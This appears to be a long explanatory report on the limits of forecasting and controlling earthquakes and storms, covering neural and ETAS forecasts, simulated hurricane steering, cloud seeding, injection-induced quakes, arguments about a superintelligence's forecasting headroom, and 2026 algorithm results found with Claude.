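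When Stockman and colleagues made that comparison on Californian data, none of five neural models beat ETAS overall. Of the five, the team ran the CSEP tests on the two that could simulate whole days of seismicity. Across the datasets, ETAS passed the test for the daily number of quakes on 88 to 96 per cent of days, one network on 69 to 86 per cent, and the other on 0.5 to 88 per cent. The networks did worst in large sequences, partly because none of them used the magnitudes of past quakes and some used only the last 20 events. In quiet periods they did better than ETAS, whose background rate never changes.

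In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a newer, hybrid design that feeds ETAS's calculations into a neural network together with the recent record. They tested it on the Italian sequence of 2016 and 2017, which destroyed much of Amatrice. When the record included quakes down to about magnitude 1.2, the hybrid forecast the timing of quakes of magnitude 3 and above better than ETAS did. It scored higher than ETAS on 55 to 58 per cent of individual quakes, a modest but fairly steady gain. The advantage shrank or vanished when they removed the small quakes from the record. On magnitudes, the hybrid had no consistent advantage over the Gutenberg-Richter law, as Zhuang and Sornette's account would suggest.

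Apparent improvements in forecasting can be unreliable when quakes are few. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, Alim (2026) rechecked a neural network's reported advantage over a simple linear model in forecasting weekly quakes in the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. The advantage disappeared once the linear model had a separate base rate for each area. A gain of 3.4 per cent remained, but it came from one week in one area, out of 4,420 combinations of week and area.

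Alim also found a fault in ETAS, which underestimates busy weeks when used with Poisson counts. Six times in the test period, an area had three or more quakes of magnitude 4.5 or above in one week, but the expected number of such cases was only 0.72. Adding one parameter for extra variability raised this to 4.45. A blind test on quakes from 2024 to September 2026 confirmed that forecasts without such an allowance understate busy weeks. That parameter would have helped emergency planners more than the neural network would have.

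### A publicised success in China

The best-known claim that AI can predict earthquakes comes from a seven-month trial in China. UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials* (2023) reported that the university's algorithm had correctly predicted 70 per cent of earthquakes a week ahead. The forecasts were made in real time, unlike those behind most such claims. According to UT Austin, the algorithm predicted 14 earthquakes to within about 200 miles (320 km), missed one and gave eight false warnings.

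The 70 per cent may be the share of weeks forecast correctly, not of earthquakes. The forecasts caught 14 of 15 earthquakes, or 93 per cent, and 14 of 22 warnings were correct, or 64 per cent. Seven months contain about 30 weeks, and the 14 correct warnings, eight false warnings and one missed earthquake account for 23 of them. If the other seven weeks had no earthquake and no warning, the forecasts were right in 21 of 30 weeks, which is 70 per cent.

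Quakes were common enough in this trial that guessing could score well. The targets were quakes of magnitude 3.5 and above, which rarely do damage, and on this reading one struck in half of all weeks. The table compares the trial's results with those of two strategies that use no signals, judging forecasts only on whether they got the week right.

| Strategy | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Weeks right |
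|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial | 14 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| Warn every week | 15 | 15 | 0 | 50% |
| Warn in 22 weeks chosen at random | 11 | 11 | 4 | 50% |

Random warnings would do as well as the trial about 1.8 per cent of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of skill for a single forecaster, but the algorithm was entered in a competition that had 600 teams in 2022, according to the Bureau of Economic Geology's *Bureau Team Wins International Earthquake Forecasting Competition* (2023). About ten of 600 random guessers would match its timing.

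The predicted places and magnitudes are less impressive than they sound. A circle with a radius of 320 km covers about 322,000 square kilometres, and if a forecaster centred it on the most active faults, many quakes would fall inside it without any warning signal. Under the Gutenberg-Richter law, three-quarters of all quakes above magnitude 3.5 fall between 3.5 and 4.1, so someone who predicted 3.8 every week would usually be within 0.3.

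Luck probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the same team came second in 2021 and first in 2022. But the team could have beaten its rivals just by knowing better where quakes usually happen and how large they usually are. To show that its signals carried new information, it would have to beat ETAS on the same weeks, and preferably over a much longer period. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) describes a suitable benchmark, with ETAS forecasts for every month from 2000 to 2023, each based on 100,000 simulated earthquake records.

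## Trials of control: steering storms and relieving faults

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, but it could also help someone change the outcome. Small differences grow in a chaotic system, so a small push at the right moment can determine which way the system goes. The controller has to know which push to give and, in real air or rock, also have the power to deliver it.

### Small pushes in a chaotic system

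Dyson's objection to von Neumann, that a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another, was the accepted view until 1990, according to Dubé and Després (1999), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*. That year Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, published a way round it. A chaotic system never settles into a repeating cycle, but it keeps passing close to cycles that it could follow if nothing disturbed it. These cycles are unstable, so the system soon drifts away from each one. The method prevents the drift:

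1. Record the system for a while, look for moments when it almost repeats itself, and choose one of the cycles this reveals.
2. Measure how fast the system leaves that cycle, and how the cycle moves when you slightly change a setting, such as a voltage.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the cycle by itself.
4. Change the setting just enough to bring the system back towards the cycle on the next round.
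5. Measure again and repeat.

A simple model of an animal population shows the arithmetic. If x is this year's population as a share of the maximum, next year's is

xₙ₊₁ = p xₙ(1 − xₙ)

With p = 3.8, the population jumps about chaotically between 0.18 and 0.95. It would stay constant at x* = 1 − 1/p = 0.737, but any small deviation from that value grows 1.8-fold every year and changes sign. To cancel the deviation, a controller changes p by

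δp = −(U/V)(xₙ − x*)

where U = −1.8 is the yearly growth factor and V = x*(1 − x*) = 0.194 is the effect of p on next year's population. If the population is 0.01 too high, the controller raises p by 0.093, or about 2.4 per cent. Next year's deviation is then 0.0008 instead of 0.018, and the next correction is less than a tenth as large.

The pushes can be small because the controller waits until the population is close to the target. If p may change by at most 0.1, the population must be within about 0.011 of the target, which typically takes a few dozen years. Ott and colleagues found that halving the largest allowed push at least doubles the average wait. Strong noise can also drive the system off the cycle, and the controller must then wait again.

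The method has worked on a magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a chemical reaction and a loop of heated fluid, according to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015). Dubé and Després wrote that von Neumann's dream "had become reality". That is fair for a laser, which returns close to a chosen state within a fraction of a second, but the atmosphere would take about 10^30 years to do so, by van den Dool's estimate. Controlling the weather therefore requires starting from today's state and using forecasts to choose the push.

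### Steering with imperfect forecasts

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tested this approach on Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963. The model circles in one of two regimes and switches between them irregularly, after 2.3 rounds on average. They tried to keep it in one regime.

One run of the model represented nature. The controller received only measurements of this run, taken every eight time steps with a typical error of 1.4. It used them to start three forecasts that reached about four rounds ahead. If any of them predicted a switch, the controller compared it with a forecast that stayed in the regime. The difference between the two gave the direction of the push, which the controller applied at each of the seven steps before the next measurement.

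Pushes of 0.05, less than 4 per cent of the typical measurement error, kept the model in one regime for 8,000 steps in 39 of 40 trials. Without pushes, it would have switched regimes about 46 times. Pushes of 0.02 worked in only two trials, and pushes of 0.5 in 21. Pushes did not work when their directions were random or when forecasts reached less than about 2.5 rounds ahead. The 0.05 pushes were larger relative to the model's own motion, at about 9 per cent of the distance the controlled model moved in one step.

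Miyoshi and Sun's controller worked with these small pushes even though its estimate of the current state was off by about 0.32, six times the size of a push. It succeeded because it pushed repeatedly, with new measurements in between, and because any state within the chosen regime was good enough. A single small push only shifts the odds slightly. Chaos amplifies the push and the error in the estimate at roughly the same rate, so waiting longer never makes the push's effect larger than the uncertainty.

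*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) later controlled the same model with smaller pushes by treating the desired outcome as if it were an observation. Longer forecasts allowed smaller pushes, because the effect of an early push has more time to grow. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), pushes of at most 0.055 kept another version of the model out of an unwanted state despite random kicks of up to 0.080. The pushes could be smaller than the kicks because, as in disaster prevention, they only had to keep the system out of certain states, not make it follow a chosen path.

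Other toy models have given similar results. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small pushes to avoid extremes in Lorenz's ring of weather variables. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) did much the same in a model with seasons and added noise. None of these models has the cascade of ever faster small swirls that makes real air hard to predict.

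### Simulated hurricanes

In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed controlling the weather with a series of small, precisely calculated changes. To find these changes, he and his colleagues ran 4D-Var, a data assimilation method, with the weather they wanted in place of the observations.

Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner, in *Using 4D-Var to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, applied this to Hurricane Iniki, which struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992. Their changes to the starting state moved the simulated storm about 100 km west within six hours. In a further experiment, Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues, in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, let the program choose how to limit the damage. It minimised

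J = (size of the change at the start) + λ × (wind damage after six hours)

where λ sets how much the damage counts. They assumed that damage begins at a wind speed of 25 metres per second and is total at 90, with a smooth curve in between. On that curve, slowing the wind from 60 to 40 metres per second cuts the share of property destroyed from 56 to 13 per cent.

The program brought Iniki's winds down to about 25 metres per second or less at the sixth hour by changing only the temperature, by up to a few degrees, but the winds strengthened rapidly afterwards. Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, also recovered in the simulation after two calmer hours. A single set of changes therefore only postpones the damage, and a controller would have to keep making them until the storm had passed or died. More encouragingly, the changes calculated for Andrew on a 20 km grid still worked in a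 more detailed model with a 7 km grid.

The main problem is the energy required, which Hoffman and colleagues call "enormous". Warming the full depth of the air by 1 °C over an area 500 km square would take about 2.5 × 10^18 joules, as much energy as all of humanity uses in a day and a half. They suggested heating the air with microwaves from solar power stations in space, but one station, supplying about 6 gigawatts, would need 13 years to deliver that much energy. They also found that halving the grid spacing more than halved the energy required, because a finer pattern of changes makes better use of the storm's sensitivities, though nobody knows how far that trend continues.

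Overpowering a hurricane is out of the question. According to an estimate by the American hurricane researcher Chris Landsea, an average one drops 15 mm of rain a day over a circle with a radius of 665 km. That is 2.1 × 10^13 kg of water, and each kilogram releases about 2.5 million joules when it condenses. The heat released is then

2.1 × 10^13 × 2.5 × 10^6 / 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10^14 watts

This power is about 30 times humanity's total energy use and more than 150 times its electricity production. About a quarter of one per cent of it maintains the winds, but even that is nearly half of the world's electricity production. Anyone trying to control a storm would therefore have to redirect the storm's own energy with a much smaller input of energy.

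Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, looked for such a push under stricter rules. They criticise earlier studies, including those of Hoffman's group, for treating an uncontrolled simulation as the known future, because no real controller would know the future. Their controller received only imperfect measurements of a simulated cyclone and made hourly 100-member ensemble forecasts. It could intervene only by removing water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the eye, and it had 72 hours to weaken the storm.

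The controller usually chose spots about 250 km from the centre, near the strongest thunderstorms. Drier air there weakened the tall clouds around the eye, so they released less heat. The central pressure rose by about 3 hectopascals and the maximum wind fell by about 5 metres per second, according to the University of Tokyo (2026). When the team limited the controller to only the few most promising points, it failed.

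Each hourly push covered less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study of ocean cooling had called for roughly 100,000. But removing half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air from a layer 500 metres deep over 1,000 square kilometres would mean extracting about 290,000 tonnes of water. Condensing that much in an hour would release heat at a rate of 200 gigawatts. This is only a three-thousandth of an average hurricane's heat, so the push is small relative to the storm it alters, but no existing machine could deliver it at sea and move to a new spot every hour. A film on the water that slows evaporation might have part of the same effect. Such films cut evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how they would behave in hurricane waves.

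The simulation also assumed generous measurements of wind, temperature and humidity, taken every 10 km, with wind errors of only 0.1 metres per second. Sawada and colleagues say they have not shown that cyclones can be controlled, and offer their method as a way to search for better interventions.

### Searching with AI models

AI weather models make it much faster to search for ways to steer a storm. Hakim and Agrawal's gradient search steered a simulated Hurricane Fiona into the American coast, and a controller could use the same method to steer storms away.

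Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used Google DeepMind's GenCast to try to reduce rainfall in forecasts of 219 cases of extreme rain from 2022. GenCast produces each forecast by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. At each stage, their method adjusted temperature and wind in the direction that would reduce rain over the target area in the following 12 hours. Each case took about eight seconds. Forecast rainfall decreased by 31 to 85 per cent, depending on how strongly they steered it.

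They compared this with a method designed to fool AI forecasts, which removed 95 per cent of the rain. In some cases the rain disappeared without falling anywhere nearby, which is physically implausible. With the new method, more rain fell in neighbouring areas. Its changes also reduced rain in a different network, GraphCast, in examples from India and Brazil, but worked only partly for a typhoon over Japan. Ueyama and colleagues have not yet tested them in a physics-based model, where changes that don't fit the balance between wind and pressure may quickly fade. The networks' 1° grid is also coarse, with cells of up to 12,000 square kilometres, so it can't show whether a smaller change would be enough.

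*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (2026) used the Chinese neural network FuXi to find the changes that would most alter a typhoon's track over five days. These changes were mostly outside the storm, in the large-scale winds and neighbouring cyclones, and they also grew in physics-based simulations. This supports Hoffman's suggestion that a controller should change the winds that steer a hurricane several days ahead, because the storm's interior changes too quickly. In *Control simulation experiments using a differentiable global climate model* (2026), Nakano, Nasuno and Kodama altered temperatures in NeuralGCM, which brought the forecast pressure pattern around Typhoon Jebi of 2018 closer to a chosen target.

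These networks don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, so they may misjudge how a small push would affect the real atmosphere. This problem matters more for control than for forecasting. Forecasters can check a network against the weather that follows, but nobody has records of how the atmosphere responds to deliberate pushes of this kind.

### Japan's plan for 2050

Japan has the most ambitious public programme, Goal 8 of its Moonshot research scheme. It began in 2022 and aims to reduce damage from typhoons and torrential rain by 2050, starting with simulations (三好, 中澤 and colleagues, 2025). One of its projects tries to make rain fall over the sea before the moist air reaches land. The Japan Science and Technology Agency reports the results in *Artificial generation of upstream maritime heavy rains to govern intense-rain-induced disasters* (2026).

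The project simulated large structures at sea that slow the wind and force moist air to rise. In a simulation of the heavy rain on the island of Kyushu in August 2021, a controller that adjusted such structures cut the total rain in the target area by about 20 per cent. In other experiments, fixed structures reduced rain by 5 to 8 per cent. The team estimates that suitable conditions occur about four times a year in that part of Japan.

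The project also dropped the idea of using microwaves to start rain clouds, because the beam would be too narrow. A one-megawatt emitter could warm the air directly above it by about 1 °C an hour, enough in principle to start a rain cloud in very moist air. But its beam would be only about 40 metres wide at a distance of 1 km, while a thundercloud is several kilometres across.

Cloud seeding looks more practical. The Cabinet Office of Japan describes a simulation in which spreading the equivalent of three tonnes of dry ice over a square 24 km wide in three hours lowered the peak rainfall by more than 10 per cent. The dry ice turns many small droplets into ice crystals, which share the available water and grow slowly, so the rain spreads over a wider area. The result depends on how well the model's formulas represent ice in clouds.

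In the winter of 2025–26 the programme began flights over Toyama Bay, on the Sea of Japan, mainly to test procedures. It released up to 30 kg of dry ice, a hundredth of the simulated amount, over four flights, and only when the wind wasn't blowing towards land. JST plans field experiments in weather control around 2030. Another Goal 8 project has tested model ships in a towing tank and found that full-size ships could seed the lower part of a typhoon under some conditions, according to JST's *Progress Report*.

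### Seeding hurricanes and clouds

Experiments on real storms go back much further. At the end of 1945, von Neumann called a meeting in Princeton at which leading scientists agreed that deliberately modifying the weather might be possible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*. Within a year, researchers at General Electric found that dry ice and silver iodide could freeze supercooled cloud droplets, which are still liquid below 0 °C.

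On 16 September 1961 an American aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and the winds near the eye weakened. This led the US government to start Project Stormfury in 1962. The project aimed to freeze supercooled water just outside the eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around the eye. The heat released was meant to build a new, wider ring. Air speeds up as it spirals inward, like a skater pulling in their arms, so air that stopped 30 km from the centre instead of 20 would move a third more slowly.

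Between 1961 and 1971 aircraft seeded four hurricanes on eight days. On four of those days the winds fell by 10 to 30 per cent. Hurricane Debbie in 1969 seemed the best case, as its winds fell by about 30 per cent on one day and about 15 per cent on another.

Later observations undermined both the theory and the evidence. Measurements from aircraft showed that hurricanes contain little supercooled water and plenty of natural ice, so silver iodide had little to freeze. They also showed that strong hurricanes often form a new outer eyewall and weaken naturally, so Debbie might have done the same without seeding. The project ended in the early 1980s without a confirmed effect.

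A larger trial could have separated seeding from natural changes, but it would have needed far more storms. To detect an average effect Δ when the outcome naturally varies by σ, researchers need roughly

n = 16 (σ/Δ)²

seeded cases and as many unseeded ones, with the usual standards of statistical evidence. If a hurricane's winds naturally change by about 15 per cent from day to day, detecting a 10 per cent effect would take 36 seeded days and 36 unseeded ones. Stormfury managed eight seeded days in ten years. For rain, where σ can be as large as the average itself, a 10 per cent effect would require 1,600 cases of each kind.

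Between 2008 and 2013, Wyoming ran one of the most careful trials on ordinary clouds, releasing silver iodide from the ground. Roy Rasmussen and colleagues reported in 2018 that 118 randomised cases had not been enough to show an effect. If seeding did nothing, a result at least as favourable would still occur about 28 per cent of the time. Simulations of the same storms with and without seeding suggested that it had increased precipitation by about 5 per cent.

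SNOWIE, an experiment in the mountains of Idaho in early 2017, avoided this problem by finding clouds that were producing almost no snow naturally. An aircraft released silver iodide while flying back and forth across the wind. Radar then showed bands of snow drifting downwind in the same zigzag pattern, which no natural process would produce. In a 2020 paper, Katja Friedrich and colleagues reported that the snow from three such cases amounted to about 120,000, 240,000 and 340,000 cubic metres of water.

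These are the best measurements of cloud seeding so far. They show that it can work, but that it produces far less water than falls in a disaster. On the first day, the snow fell over about 2,300 square kilometres and averaged 0.05 mm of water. The three cases together produced 700,000 cubic metres. During the Valencia disaster of 2024, more than that fell in one day on the square kilometre around the rain gauge at Turís.

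Seeding also can't create moisture, so it works only in air that already holds more water vapour than it can keep, as Miyoshi and Sun note. The Cabinet Office of Japan counts 57 countries that publicly run or study weather modification, most of them presumably to increase rain or reduce hail. No field trial has yet shown that people can weaken a hurricane or prevent a flood.

Better forecasts could make future trials easier to judge. Hoffman and colleagues suggested predicting the range of outcomes for an untreated cloud, checking such predictions on many unseeded clouds, and then looking for treated clouds whose outcomes fall outside the range. A narrower predicted range reduces the number of cases a trial needs. The same evidence would matter in court if someone steered a storm away from one city and it struck another.

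### Water pressure and earthquakes

People have changed the timing of earthquakes, at first by accident. In March 1962 the US Army began pumping waste from a chemical weapons plant near Denver into a well 3.7 km deep. Earthquakes began the next month in an area where they had been rare. They became less frequent when the army stopped pumping for a year and more frequent when it resumed. The geologist David Evans pointed out the connection in 1965, and the army stopped permanently in February 1966.

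Water under pressure pushes the two sides of a fault apart. The shear stress a fault can withstand is

τ = f(σ − P)

where f is the friction coefficient, σ the stress that presses the sides together and P the water pressure. With f = 0.6, raising the pressure by 1 megapascal lowers the fault's strength by 0.6 megapascals. On a fault where stress builds up by 3 megapascals in 300 years, this brings failure 60 years closer.

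The largest Denver earthquake, of about magnitude 5, came in August 1967, eighteen months after the pumping had stopped, while the pressure was still spreading outwards. Pressure takes about L²/D to travel a distance L through rock, where D is the rock's diffusivity. In fractured rock with a diffusivity of 1 square metre per second, it travels about 7 km in eighteen months. Any attempt to control a fault with water is subject to this delay.

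The US Geological Survey then tested the effect at Rangely, an oil field in western Colorado where water injection was already causing small quakes. Barry Raleigh and two colleagues, who published the results in 1976, measured the stress in the rock and, in the laboratory, the friction of rock samples. They calculated that the fault should slip when the water pressure exceeded 25.7 megapascals. When engineers pumped water out and the pressure fell below that level, quakes near the wells almost stopped. Raising the pressure again brought the quakes back, and lowering it a second time stopped them.

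Rangely remains the clearest demonstration of earthquake control. The researchers predicted the threshold from measurements and then crossed it in both directions, so their result is much less likely to be a coincidence than Stormfury's results from eight days of seeding. But the quakes were small, the fault was within reach of existing wells, and the stress on it was easier to measure than the stress on a major plate boundary.

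### Making a fault slip slowly

Ioannis Stefanou, an engineer in France, has worked since 2019 on a theory for controlling larger faults. The aim is to constantly adjust the water pressure so that a fault releases its stored energy through slow slip, which causes no shaking. Stefanou begins with a block that a spring pulls across a rough surface. If friction falls faster than the spring relaxes, the block jumps, as a fault does in an earthquake. A controller measures the movement and lowers the water pressure whenever the block speeds up, so that the surfaces press together harder and regain the lost friction.

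Suppose that a tenfold increase in sliding speed lowers a fault's friction coefficient from 0.600 to 0.593 and that the net stress clamping the fault is 100 megapascals. To keep the fault's resistance at 60 megapascals, the controller has to lower the water pressure by 1.2 megapascals, which raises the clamping stress to 60/0.593, or 101.2 megapascals.

The controller needs only rough bounds on the friction and stress, because it measures the slip and corrects for errors. Predicting the day of an earthquake, by contrast, would require knowing the stress and strength almost exactly. In 2023 Diego Gutiérrez-Oribio, Stefanou and two colleagues reported that such controllers had worked in simulations and in the laboratory, even with uncertain friction.

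A real fault is much harder to control than a block, because the pressure has to change before the slip accelerates into an earthquake. In rock with a diffusivity of 0.1 square metres per second, a pressure change takes more than a day to travel 100 metres and about four months to travel 1 km. An earthquake rupture covers 1 km in less than half a second. Pumping is too slow to stop a rupture once it has started, so the controller would have to detect and correct the slow slip that comes before it, if there is any.

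A fault 300 km long and locked to a depth of 15 km would also need 4,500 wells to have one for every square kilometre, and some would be deeper than any hole yet drilled. Even then, the wells would be too far apart to control patches a few metres or a few hundred metres wide, where an earthquake can begin.

### A thousand magnitude 6 earthquakes

A simpler proposal is to set off many small earthquakes so that the large one never comes. It fails on arithmetic. The energy that an earthquake radiates grows with its magnitude M as

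E ∝ 10^(1.5M)

An increase of one magnitude therefore means about 32 times the energy, and an increase of two means 1,000 times. The table shows how many smaller quakes would release as much energy as one of magnitude 8, and how often they would have to occur if the fault took 300 years to store that energy.

| Magnitude | Number equal to one magnitude 8 | Interval over 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 | 9 years |
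| 6 | 1,000 | 110 days |
| 5 | 32,000 | 3.5 days |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 2.6 hours |

A magnitude 6 earthquake can kill people and wreck buildings nearby, and this plan would require one every few months for three centuries, or one every 11 days to finish in 30 years. Natural small quakes don't release enough energy to take the place of a large one. For every magnitude 8 there are only about 100 of magnitude 6, which together release a tenth of its energy.

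The plan could also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Under the Gutenberg-Richter law, about one in 100 earthquakes that reach magnitude 6 grows to magnitude 8, if the fault is large enough. If deliberately triggered quakes grew in the same way, the chance of setting off a magnitude 8 would pass 50 per cent by the 69th quake, with more than 900 still to be triggered. The risk might fall as the programme relieved the fault, but it would have relieved little at the start, when the fault is closest to failure.

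Engineers have set off an earthquake much larger than they intended. In Pohang, South Korea, a geothermal project pumped water into rock about 4 km down to create cracks for extracting heat. The operators planned to reduce or stop the pumping if quakes became too large. In November 2017, two months after the last injection, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake injured more than 100 people. A government-appointed panel concluded in 2019 that the water had triggered the quake on an unmapped fault.

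## The argument over what a superintelligence could do

People who study the risks of AI care about the limits of forecasting because, if enough intelligence could make storms and earthquakes predictable, a superintelligence would have an enormous advantage over humans in dealing with the physical world. They call the gap between human skill and the best possible skill "headroom". *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains the idea with games. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because most people learn to play it perfectly as children. Chess has had plenty, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. Pinball has little, because after a few bounces nobody can work out where the ball will go. The dispute is over whether disaster forecasting has plenty of headroom, like chess, or little, like pinball.

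### Noise and the pinball

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson carried out the AI Impacts investigation. They allow a superintelligence as much cognitive ability, computing power and memory as one likes. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Some systems that people care about, such as the weather, are chaotic, so small uncertainties in them grow exponentially.
2. Every measurement has some error, and thermal and quantum noise would remain even with perfect instruments.
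3. After a limited time, therefore, nobody can predict such a system in detail, however intelligent they are.
4. Acting skilfully requires predicting what one's actions will lead to.
5. In dealing with chaotic systems, therefore, extra intelligence soon stops bringing much extra skill.

To show how fast the uncertainty grows, AI Impacts reduces pinball to a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are L = 5 cm wide. Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at angles that differ by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, and the balls then travel at least 5 cm to the next disk. By then the distance between them is at least

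2L × d/R = 5d

If the two balls are at first an atom's width apart (10^(−10) metres), then after 12 bounces they are 5^12 times as far apart, or 2.4 cm. One ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it completely. Better aim adds few predictable bounces. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows about three, and one that is a million times more accurate adds fewer than nine.

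AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as a limit in principle, which is too strict. Quantum physics rules out knowing an object's exact position and speed together, but the restriction is weaker for heavier objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at 1 metre per second, the smallest possible error is around 10^(−17) metres, which would allow about 22 bounces instead of 12. This correction hardly weakens the argument, since ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces.

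Weather is harder to predict than the pinball example suggests. Every fivefold gain in precision makes one more pinball bounce predictable, without limit, but small swirls in turbulent air amplify errors faster than large ones do, so added precision eventually stops extending the forecast. Simulations suggest that thermal noise alone can make kilometre-wide swirls unpredictable within minutes. The first three steps of the argument are therefore well supported for storms, though the exact limit for a whole weather system remains uncertain.

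They are less convincing for earthquakes. AI Impacts notes that any chaos in the Earth's mantle, the hot rock whose slow movement drives the plates, probably takes at least 100,000 years to amplify an error noticeably. It therefore attributes the difficulty of predicting earthquakes to the lack of measurements inside faults and the contrast between the slow mantle and the sudden breaking of rock, rather than to chaos. But the sensitivity that matters is in the fault. In the experiments on acrylic plates, tiny differences in the first slip went with large differences in the time before a fast rupture. AI Impacts is also too optimistic about volcanoes, which it considers predictable because they typically give signs before erupting. Observatories have often failed to turn such signs into timely alerts.

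### Computation and the band gap

A different argument for firm limits comes from computational physics. Even when the laws and the starting state are known, the calculation may take too long to be useful. The standard example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and how much sunlight a solar cell absorbs, so engineers want to calculate it exactly for any new material.

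In principle, solving Schrödinger's equation is enough to simulate matter, but electrons affect one another, so the calculation has to cover every combination of their positions. With ten grid points in each direction, N electrons have 10^(3N) combinations. One unit of table salt, a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and therefore 10^84 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

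Physicists use approximations instead. A fast one, the local-density approximation (LDA), treats each electron as if it moved through a uniform cloud of the others. A more careful one, called GW, describes how the electrons respond to each other. The work grows roughly as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, larger systems take this long:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
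|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. In tests that Mark van Schilfgaarde and two colleagues published in 2006, the best form of GW was off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. A superintelligence might find a better approximation, but there is no guarantee that a fast and accurate one exists. People who say that it "would figure something out" are assuming that one does, which is a mathematical claim they usually can't support.

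This warning is fair, and simulating the atmosphere at half-millimetre resolution is an even more extreme case of a calculation that is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The best reply is that someone who asks for a band gap wants only one number, not 10^84, and imperfect methods have been good enough to make the field useful. Physicists use rough calculations to discard most of a long list of candidate materials, apply slower methods to the rest, and make only the best few in the laboratory. AI weather models take a similar shortcut when they leave out the small swirls and still forecast the large pattern well.

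*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, makes this reply in general form, against the view that AI can't become very powerful because most important problems get steeply harder as they grow. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern finding the exact best answer in the worst case, while people mostly need a good answer in an ordinary case. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. No known method solves every large case quickly, but programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Branwen adds that a powerful agent can use faster hardware, gather more resources or change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor for their robots.

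Faster computers improve weather simulation only slowly. A computer a thousand times faster allows a horizontal grid about ten times finer, and most of the remaining gain would have to come from other improvements. More importantly, forecasters work from measurements with gaps and errors, whereas the travelling salesman has a complete map. No calculation can recover a detail of the atmosphere that left no trace in the measurements. Similarly, even an exact solution for pure silicon wouldn't give the exact band gap of a particular lump of silicon, because that also depends on impurities that nobody has measured.

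### Two barriers that fell in October 2026

Both sides can cite recent events in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. Most experts believed that nobody could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier on why they believed it. The main reason was that many people had tried and failed, although, according to the notes, this is not mathematical evidence.

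*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. Both problems reduce to calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Ordinary fast multiplication calculates every entry, but the new method skips steps needed only for the unwanted ones. The two researchers had earlier tried similar approaches without success, using other algebraic identities. The new method uses an identity from 1981 that has the right structure.

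The practical gain is tiny. The new 3SUM exponent reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0008. That is a gain of 1.7 per cent for a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need about 10^376 numbers for the work to be halved. These figures exclude the fixed overhead, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

Later that month, Anthropic (2026) used another algorithm that Claude had found to refute the more famous Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, in *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. It held that the time needed to solve this problem must grow exponentially with n. But Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that the new algorithm is faster than brute force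 only for problems with more than 10^10,000 variables.

The failure of many clever people to find a shortcut is weak evidence that there is none, and finding one may still make no practical difference. But later versions of a shortcut may improve on the first. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent for multiplying matrices from 3 to 2.81, and it is now below 2.372. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presents a different 3SUM algorithm in only about five pages and extends it to a family of related problems that the original method couldn't handle.

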